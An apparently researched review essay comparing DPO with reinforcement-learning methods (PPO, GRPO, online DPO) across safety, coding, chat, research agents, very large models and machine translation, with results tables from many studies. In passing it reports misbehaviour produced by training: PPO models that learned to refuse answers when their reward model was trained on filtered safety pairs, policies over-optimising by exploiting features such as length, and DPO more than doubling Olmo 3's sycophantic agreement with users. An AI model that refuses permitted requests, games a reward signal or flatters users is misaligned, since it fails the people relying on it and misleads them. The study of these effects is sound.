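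GPT-4 and human raters ranked the methods in the same order, though less decisively. The raters preferred tuned PPO to offline DPO in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, with ties in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead was only 38% to 33%. When Xu and colleagues trained on just one part of the dialogue data, PPO's reward fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's.

### Safety training and the starting model

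Xu and colleagues' safety experiments show how much DPO depends on the match between its reference policy and its data. They used the SafeRLHF dataset, whose labels cover both helpfulness and safety. If both responses in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one; otherwise, they preferred the safer one. They started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The dataset's own evaluation models scored the results, measuring helpfulness relative to a model the dataset's makers had released.

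| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
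| PPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses moved the reference policy closer to the data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. Some of that gain probably came from imitation alone. The fine-tuned model appears to be the SFT model in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, which already gave safe responses 52.1% of the time, 10.5 points more than the Alpaca model. PPO reached almost the same safety rate from either starting model because it learned from its own responses.

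Iterative DPO also learned from its own responses, and it matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful. The labels may partly explain this, because with pairs of two safe responses filtered out, the data no longer indicate which of two safe answers is more useful. When PPO's reward model was trained on such data, PPO often refused to answer and its helpfulness fell to −8.04, well below DPO's −2.86. If iterative DPO's reward model was trained on the same filtered pairs, it would have given refusals higher scores too.

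### Programs checked by tests

The largest gaps between DPO and PPO are in code generation. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem. The public tests in the problem description filter these programs, and up to 10 are then run on hidden tests. With Code Llama 34B, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2%, and offline DPO none. The earlier AlphaCode, a larger model, solved 16.4%.

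PPO had a more informative training signal than offline DPO. With PPO, the policy generated its own programs for up to 16 passes through the problems, and a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The tests set this reward directly, without a learned reward model. Offline DPO trained the policy for one pass on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, with no feedback on the policy's own programs.

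That difference could explain why DPO failed to improve, but not why it scored 0%. A run that learned nothing would have stayed near 15%, so this one destroyed an ability the model already had. Xu and colleagues report that it produced "many meaningless code snippets". They chose the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score. Applying the same rule to DPO, with checkpoints saved early enough, would have kept something close to the SFT model. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate. The result shows that DPO can collapse badly on such data, but it doesn't show that a careful developer would end up with a useless model.

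DPO also collapsed on APPS when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, solving only 0.24% of the problems. The same pretrained model had solved about 8.5% with a few examples in its prompt. Starting from the SFT model, DPO solved 12.8%, almost the same as the SFT model alone. PPO solved 13.8% starting from the pretrained model and 15.1% starting from the SFT model.

The CodeContests comparison seems to begin with an SFT model, so a better starting point may not have been enough. The rejected programs also came from the dataset, and the policy may have been unlikely to write them. If so, the squeezing effect described in the previous section could explain the meaningless output.

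Iterative DPO's results on APPS are harder to attribute to a single bad run. The policy wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests labelled them almost perfectly. The table gives averages over all problems, calculated from the published scores for the three difficulty levels.

| Code Llama | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 11.2% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| 13 billion parameters | 12.7% | 12.0% | 15.1% |
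| 34 billion parameters | 14.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Iterative DPO lowered the score at every size. PPO did not help the smallest model either, but its advantage grew with size.

Many of the preferred programs came from the dataset rather than the policy, because Xu and colleagues used a correct dataset solution when all five of the policy's attempts failed. Even the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved only about 15% of the test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were nearly as hard, most pairs contained a dataset solution and one of the policy's own programs, and DPO could lower its loss by learning how the two sources differ in style.

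Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched GRPO in mathematics, though they skipped problems for which the policy produced no correct answer. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, online DPO scored 32.9% and GRPO 33.6%, compared with 28.8% for offline DPO. DPO can therefore work on tasks with checkable answers, at least when the policy can already solve some of the problems.

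### The same labels for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the separate effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. To compare algorithms, they trained one model on each of five datasets with DPO, and another with PPO and a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

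| Skill | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| All | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant but small. Some of the larger differences each depend on a single dataset. On Chatbot Arena data, safety fell to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, apparently because the site's visitors often prefer toxic answers. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. The Nectar dataset accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and most of DPO's lead in truthfulness.

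The coding result is more consistent, since PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets. PPO improved on the SFT model's coding performance every time, while DPO made it worse on three datasets. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, although none of the datasets was mainly about mathematics. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this explains the PPO models' better reasoning.

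The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best results came from UltraFeedback, which averages each response's ratings on several qualities.

When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, best-of-16 selection improved considerably, but PPO's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model trained on more varied data scored much higher on a test of reward models, but PPO's results were slightly worse with it. These findings limit how much of DPO's shortfall on general benchmarks could come from its lack of a reward model.

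The reward model had a clearer advantage when Ivison and colleagues used unlabelled prompts chosen for a particular task, since PPO can train on such prompts, unlike offline DPO. Using the questions from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not help PPO and could seriously harm its performance. With a model based on Llama 3 8B, PPO's reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6 after this change, far below DPO's 56.2.

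### Models that reason before they answer

More recent models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers usually teach this with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, extended this training to everyday requests. The policy first plans its response, and a reward model scores only the final text. They trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same 7,500 or so prompts, starting from base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

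They call their DPO on-policy, but it was offline, because the pairs came from eight responses to each prompt that they sampled only once, from the model before DPO. The table gives averages over the four models, all of which first learned the planning format by SFT. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit rules, such as not using commas.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
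| Average of seven main benchmarks | 34.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 |
| Three chat benchmarks | 17.7 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| IFEval | 62.8 | 59.2 | 53.5 | 50.1 |

On the main benchmarks, DPO improved a little under half as much as GRPO, a ratio similar to that between offline and online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. In mathematics, the three methods were almost equal. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the modest gains in mathematics to a reward model trained largely on general chat, which gave GRPO little useful feedback.

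The order is reversed on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit rules. All three methods lowered the models' scores, and DPO lowered them least. Methods that improved chat scores more also lowered IFEval scores more. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response has followed such a rule.

The lead of PPO and GRPO in chat, and their loss on IFEval, may come partly from a weak KL penalty rather than from the algorithms. Both used a coefficient of 0.001 with a reward model whose scores had a standard deviation of almost 14, so the penalty would hardly have restrained them. DPO used β = 0.1, although the coefficients are not directly comparable.

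The gaps were widest when Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base models directly, without SFT. Llama's average rose from 1.4 to only 4.3 with DPO, but to 25.6 with PPO and 28.7 with GRPO. A base model writes few good responses, so a single batch of samples gives DPO little to learn from, whereas an online method can build on each small improvement. With Qwen, DPO raised the average from 10.6 to 22.9 and GRPO raised it to 36.4, but PPO lowered it to 10.0. PPO and GRPO used the same reward model, yet their Qwen averages differed by more than those of DPO and GRPO.

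### Research agents

For agents that search the web, generating fresh samples requires search fees as well as computing time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent in *OffSeeker*. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They therefore trained their own agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline.

OffSeeker's training began with SFT of Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

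| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker with DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. WebExplorer-8B does better on both versions of BrowseComp, which require long searches for obscure facts.

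The comparison shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but it does not isolate the effect of DPO, because the two agents learned from different data. Most of OffSeeker's performance came from SFT, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The largest gain, on GAIA, is four questions out of 103. OffSeeker also scored 56.3 on GAIA in a separate test of context length, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

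Gains from online reinforcement learning vary widely among the other agents in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 by 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. It raised DeepDive-9B's score by only 0.7 points on the English version of BrowseComp and lowered it by 0.6 on the Chinese version. A fair test would train the same SFT agent with DPO and with GRPO on the same tasks, then compare both scores and search fees.

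### Where the gap is large

Reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage over DPO when good answers are rare at the start and a reliable judge can score new attempts, as in competition programming or training a base model without SFT. Online methods also gain considerably more than offline DPO on open-ended chat, but they are often trained with a reward model that resembles the benchmark's AI judge, so some of the difference may be stylistic.

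The gap between DPO and reinforcement learning is small for short summaries, and for general knowledge and reasoning when both methods learn from the same labels. Exploration can find fewer improvements when the policy already writes good answers. The gap can also disappear or reverse on skills that the reward model scores inaccurately, as happened on MATH-500 and IFEval. The gap remains uncertain for research agents because the published results don't separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the data.

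Even a well-controlled ranking may not hold at another model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO and other methods under identical conditions and finds that their ranking changes between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, an online method related to GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 points.

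## What larger models have shown

The paper that introduced DPO in 2023 tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still summarises DPO's main limitation as "Larger-scale testing remains open", but developers have used the method on models of up to 405 billion parameters. This is good evidence that DPO runs at that size, though training can run smoothly and add little. The evidence that DPO improves such models is fair, and the evidence on whether an online method would improve them more is thin.

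### Over-optimisation and model size

The 2023 paper also left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops falling once the preferred response is far enough ahead. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

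With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. When β was small, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Further training made the summaries worse while the policy kept drifting.

An earlier study of RLHF had described the same pattern with a formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

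R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At four times the KL divergence of the peak, 61% of the peak value remains, and at 7.4 times nothing does. The formula fitted DPO's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, though, so the data establish the rise and fall better than they establish this particular law.

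Model size made a clear difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy at the same settings, had low win rates and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. Length may be part of the reason. Rafailov and colleagues found that a policy's preference for length could explain a much larger share of the implicit reward on new responses for the smallest model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Correcting the loss for length did not eliminate over-optimisation, so length cannot be the only feature that policies exploit.

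The same study qualifies the worry about preferred responses losing probability. If SFT has trained the reference policy on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly samples from it. The average of log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell and got worse only later. Some loss of probability therefore accompanies any improvement and is harmful only when it becomes too large.

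The proofs had already shown that the DPO loss leaves the probability of unseen responses undetermined, and Rafailov and colleagues attributed over-optimisation to this gap. They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. After SFT on one preferred sequence and preference training on a single pair, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

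These results suggest that larger models tolerate DPO better, but 6.9 billion parameters is only slightly more than the 6 billion of the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models.

### Three reports on very large models

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from their developers' accounts. Three of these accounts describe in some detail the use of DPO on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

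Meta ran six rounds of training on Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta began each round by training a reward model on all the human comparisons collected so far. The reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the language model on these and other examples before running DPO. For the DPO pairs, people compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale. Meta discarded pairs rated at the two weakest levels. It mainly used the newest comparisons, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds, so that the pairs would resemble what the policy would write.

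Llama 3 is therefore an example of iterative DPO on nearly on-policy data. It provides little evidence about offline DPO on an old dataset, and none about training without a reward model, since Meta used one to select many of the SFT examples.

*Tulu 3* (2024), by a team that included Lambert, is an open recipe for training the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For each prompt, the team drew responses from four models in a large pool, and for some prompts it paired a response from its own SFT model with one from another model. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The team used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. The 70-billion-parameter model trained once on the resulting 334,302 pairs.

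The newest of the three, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes a Swiss family of open models. The developers used only online DPO on the 8-billion-parameter version. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version offline DPO first, which broadly improved its abilities, and then online DPO on the same prompts.

| Model | Source of the pairs | Judge | Schedule | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Two different models, usually recent ones | People | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | None |
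| Tülu 3 70B | A pool of models, plus the SFT model | GPT-4o | One pass | Reinforcement learning with answer checkers |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | A fixed dataset, then the policy itself | A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters | Offline DPO, then online DPO | Self-distillation towards a written charter |

### Keeping the training stable

None of these teams reports that DPO becomes unworkable at large sizes, but some problems known from small models did appear, and the developers had to change the loss.

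Meta found that Llama 3 sometimes repeated the end of a response or stopped abruptly. It traced this to formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message. These tokens appear in both responses of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta left them out of the loss and added 0.2 times the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred response, to preserve formatting and keep that response from losing probability. So the side effect in the first numerical example of DPO training, where the preferred response loses probability, was still a problem at 405 billion parameters.

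The Tülu 3 team used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The implicit reward becomes

(β / |y|) · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where |y| is the length. The team set β to 5, so the coefficient was 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.01 for one of 500. Long responses can have large log-ratios simply because they contain many tokens, and the division removes that advantage.

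In an early test on UltraFeedback, length-normalised DPO was the only method that improved on the SFT model's average score of 55.7. It reached 57.3, while ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and PPO 55.5. The comparison was uneven, because the team tried six settings of length-normalised DPO and only one of ordinary DPO. Scores across those six settings ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

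Learning rates caused similar trouble at 70 billion parameters. With the final mixture of pairs, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ gave an average score of 74.4, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave 71.1. With an earlier mixture, the higher rate scored 1.6 points better. Other developers chose higher rates still. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a new search for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 found 2 × 10⁻⁶ best, and Meta used 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3, fifty times the Tülu 3 rate on a much larger model. The losses and data differed too, but there is no sign of a simple rule for carrying settings over from a small model.

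A network's structure can matter as well as its size. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and balancing terms added to training keep the router from overusing some of them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run on such a model in which training converged but benchmark accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. It notes that the same recipe caused no such drop in a model without experts. Instella-MoE's developers suspected that the balancing terms, tuned for the high learning rates of earlier training, were too strong for DPO's low one. When they switched the terms off, DPO improved helpfulness without hurting reasoning. Many of the largest current models use experts, so this failure could be more relevant to them than any result from Pythia.

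Memory is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The reference model is a second copy of the model, which at 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. The Tülu 3 team computed the reference model's probabilities for all pairs once, stored them and removed the model from memory. Training then took 19 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. This works for offline DPO because the responses are known in advance, but in online DPO the reference model has to score new responses throughout training.

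### What DPO adds to a large model

Tülu 3 shows the benefit most clearly because it reports scores after each training stage for all three model sizes. The table gives the change in score from the SFT model to the DPO model on the ten benchmarks that all three sizes share. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
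| Average of all ten | +3.9 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| Average of the other nine | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| GSM8K | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Safety | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

DPO made each model much better at the chat benchmark, and the gain hardly depended on model size. On the other benchmarks, the gain shrank as the models grew, to almost nothing at 405 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect. The largest SFT model already solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, so it could not improve by 8 points. But it solved only 63.4% of the MATH problems, and DPO lowered that score.

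Chance may account for some of the differences. When the team repeated SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider spread than the whole gain from DPO at 405 billion parameters. The team also used these same benchmarks to choose its mixture of pairs, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they would on new tests.

A shortage of better examples is another possible cause. The final Tülu 3 mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 points at 70 billion. The team attributes this to most of UltraFeedback's responses coming from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta had a related problem when generating programming examples for SFT. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved considerably when trained on a larger model's output, but the 405-billion-parameter model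 gained nothing from training on its own output until Meta ran the programs and used the results as feedback.

Gains can shrink as models grow under reinforcement learning as well as DPO. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) measured the effect of reinforcement learning on policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters, all trained with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew.

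Answer checkers may avoid this limit because their reliability does not depend on the size of the policy. The Tülu 3 team used them after DPO, in a stage it calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR raised the MATH score by 1.7 and 0.7 points on the two smaller models. At 405 billion parameters it added 7.4 points, which more than reversed the drop caused by DPO. The three runs do not show a clear trend with scale, however, because the 70-billion-parameter run barely changed the policy (its KL divergence stayed below 1), which the team attributes to a low learning rate.

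All these figures compare a model before and after DPO, not DPO with other training. Between the two measurements, the Tülu 3 models also received new prompts, responses from other strong models and GPT-4o's judgements. A matched run would use the same material differently, for instance by imitating the preferred responses, or would skip DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. Developers of large models rarely publish such runs, presumably because they are expensive.

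There are two partial exceptions. The Tülu 3 team ran RLVR on GSM8K from both a DPO model and the SFT model it was trained from. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually did better on the test. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes models of up to 32 billion parameters, reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the developers' model worse. The same responses helped when the developers paired them with much weaker ones and ran DPO. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the contrast within each pair that it could not learn by imitation through SFT, in line with the experiments of Geng and colleagues.

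Average scores can also hide side effects. *Olmo 3* built half of its 250,000 or so main pairs without a judge, using Qwen3 32B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. GPT judged the other half. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gives in to a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the unjudged pairs alone led to more of this behaviour than training on the judged pairs alone. Always preferring the larger model's response also teaches any other habits that distinguish it from the smaller model.

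### Whether the gap to online training closes

The controlled experiments on smaller models give conflicting results on the effect of size. Tang and colleagues found that online training's advantage shrank only slowly as they enlarged their policies to 11 billion parameters, and in the RSO experiments a policy of that size still gained from newly labelled samples. But in Xu and colleagues' programming tests, PPO's lead over iterative DPO was larger at 34 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

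Results from very small models help reconcile these findings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 32.5% on GSM8K with the online method SGRPO, slightly below the best offline methods, although SGRPO used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0% and beat every offline method, because the larger model solved enough problems by itself to produce useful training data. Increasing model size can therefore widen the gap between online and offline methods while the task is hard for the model, and narrow it once the model already does well. If that is right, the gap for a large model will depend on the task, because chat will be easy for it and some competition problems nearly impossible.

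Direct evidence from large models is scarce. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially on IFEval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports this result in one sentence, without scores or details of the PPO runs. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that DPO beat PPO on IFEval. Meta's finding is a good reason to consider DPO for large models, but it is weak evidence that DPO is better than reinforcement learning in general.

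The Tülu 3 team made a more careful comparison during development, using the same prompts for both methods. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much computing. The team had not tuned its reward model and acknowledges that more effort might have raised PPO's score, as tuning did for Xu and colleagues.

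Developers who have tried online DPO prefer it to offline DPO. Mistral used it, with a reward model as the judge, for its Ministral 3 models, which have up to 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the result as significantly better aligned with human preferences than SFT or offline DPO. Online training also reduced the number of responses that never end. Offline DPO cannot teach a model to reject such responses unless its dataset contains them, which is unlikely. This advantage does not obviously depend on model size, and it may be one reason the Apertus developers added an online stage at 70 billion parameters.

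### DPO's place in current pipelines

DPO's role in training large models has changed about once a year. Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO in 2023. A year later it used no online reinforcement learning for Llama 3, as RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* notes, and DPO became the main preference method. Tülu 3 then placed DPO between SFT and a short stage of reinforcement learning, an order that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 kept.

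With reasoning models, training shifted towards reinforcement learning. In Lambert's summary, DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, more SFT, and a final run of reinforcement learning that used reward models for general preferences.

Some developers have kept DPO but reduced its role. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a collection of public details about these models, gives the same order. Meta's announcement, quoted on the web page *llama 4*, attributes the change to the finding that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model". This fits the doubt about exploration, because a policy that already produces a narrow range of answers gives reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to discover. A heavy DPO stage could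 therefore limit the training that follows it. The Apertus developers also put DPO after reinforcement learning in their 8-billion-parameter model.

Other developers still use DPO to prepare models for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes adapting existing models to specialist documents without a separate SFT stage. It applies DPO first on broad preferences and then on research tasks that require many steps, and presents the result as a better starting point for reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of Meta's experience. The amount of DPO, the data or the starting model would have to explain the difference, but neither account includes an experiment that tests this.

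The most prominent recent alternative is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train several copies of a model with extensive reinforcement learning, each in a different field such as coding or mathematics. A final model then generates responses and learns to match the probabilities that these specialist teachers assign to each token. Like online DPO, this trains the model on its own responses, but it provides much more feedback, because the teachers' probabilities cover every token, while a preference pair records only one choice between two whole responses. Lambert traces the modern form to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models that use it, each with at least nine teachers. GLM-5 combines it with three stages of reinforcement learning. The general outline has no DPO stage, although Lambert stresses that recipes vary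 widely.

Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic preferences, and considers it only "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. He expects the gap to become permanent, since developers who have built large reinforcement learning systems for reasoning can also use them for preferences. DPO's main advantage at scale was avoiding the cost of building such a system, which matters less to a company that already has one.

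It is unknown how far this applies to the strongest models, because their developers have not released full details of their training. When the Tülu 3 team checked in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had published its post-training data.

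## What machine translation studies have shown

Translation allows less variation than a task like giving advice, because it has to carry over everything in the source text and add nothing. Two competent translations of a sentence therefore often differ by only a few words. The log-ratios of any words they share at the start cancel in the DPO loss, so training acts only on the first difference and what follows it. As described earlier, similar responses also tend to have similar gradients and can lose probability together.

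Translation researchers also have ready-made metrics for scoring translations. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and they also compare a translation with a reference. Quality estimation models such as CometKiwi need only the source and the translation. All these networks can serve as explicit reward models, so a developer who uses DPO for translation seldom lacks one. The developer mainly has to decide whether to use it once, to label pairs, or throughout a reinforcement learning run.

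Preference training can help machine translation even though example translations are plentiful, partly because many of the examples are poor. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, cite an audit of two large web collections in which 15% and 32% of the sentence pairs did not match in meaning. Even careful human translations tend to keep traces of the source language's grammar and word order, and readers prefer text without them.

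### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

The earliest of these studies used DPO to imitate minimum Bayes risk decoding, a compute-intensive way of choosing translations. The model samples several translations of a sentence, and a metric scores each one against all the others as if they were references. The translation with the highest average score is chosen. Suppose the metric gives samples A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.4. The averages are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so A is chosen as the closest to a consensus. With 32 samples, this takes about 1,000 comparisons per sentence.

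In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure once on a small set of source sentences and turned the rankings into preference pairs. They mostly paired the best translation with the middle one and the middle one with the worst. They used BLEURT as the metric and needed no human translations or labels. They trained versions of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, to translate Chinese and French to and from English.

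On Chinese-to-English news from the 2021 test set of WMT, the field's annual competition, DPO raised the BLEURT score of a translation-tuned BLOOMZ from 60.3 to 63.9. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with 32 samples had reached 63.4, so DPO gave the model the full benefit of that method while still translating in a single pass. DPO worked less well where the decoding method itself improved translations little. For French to English, applying DPO after SFT lowered the COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4.

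In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) questioned the quality of human reference translations. KIWI-XXL, a large quality estimation model, rated the output of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, above the human translation for 73% of sentences translated into English. They took about 2,000 sentences for each of ten directions, to and from English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each sentence had three translations, from a person, GPT-4 and ALMA. KIWI-XXL and a second model, XCOMET, scored all three, and the highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed the preference pair.

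Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) changes the DPO loss in two ways. It replaces the reference policy with a uniform distribution, whose probabilities cancel, and it adds an imitation term for the preferred translation:

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

Without a reference policy, training needs only one model in memory and one pass through it for each translation. The loss also starts at a different value. In the first numerical example of DPO training, DPO's loss started at 0.693, whereas CPO's first term would start at 1.099 with β = 1, because the policy initially makes the rejected response twice as likely as the preferred one. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues justify dropping the reference policy by proving that this term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss. However, that loss uses the unknown ideal distribution of preferred translations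 as its reference policy, not the starting model, so the theorem links CPO only loosely to ordinary DPO.

The table gives average scores on the WMT tests of 2021 and 2022.

| Model | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, 13 billion parameters | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
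| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

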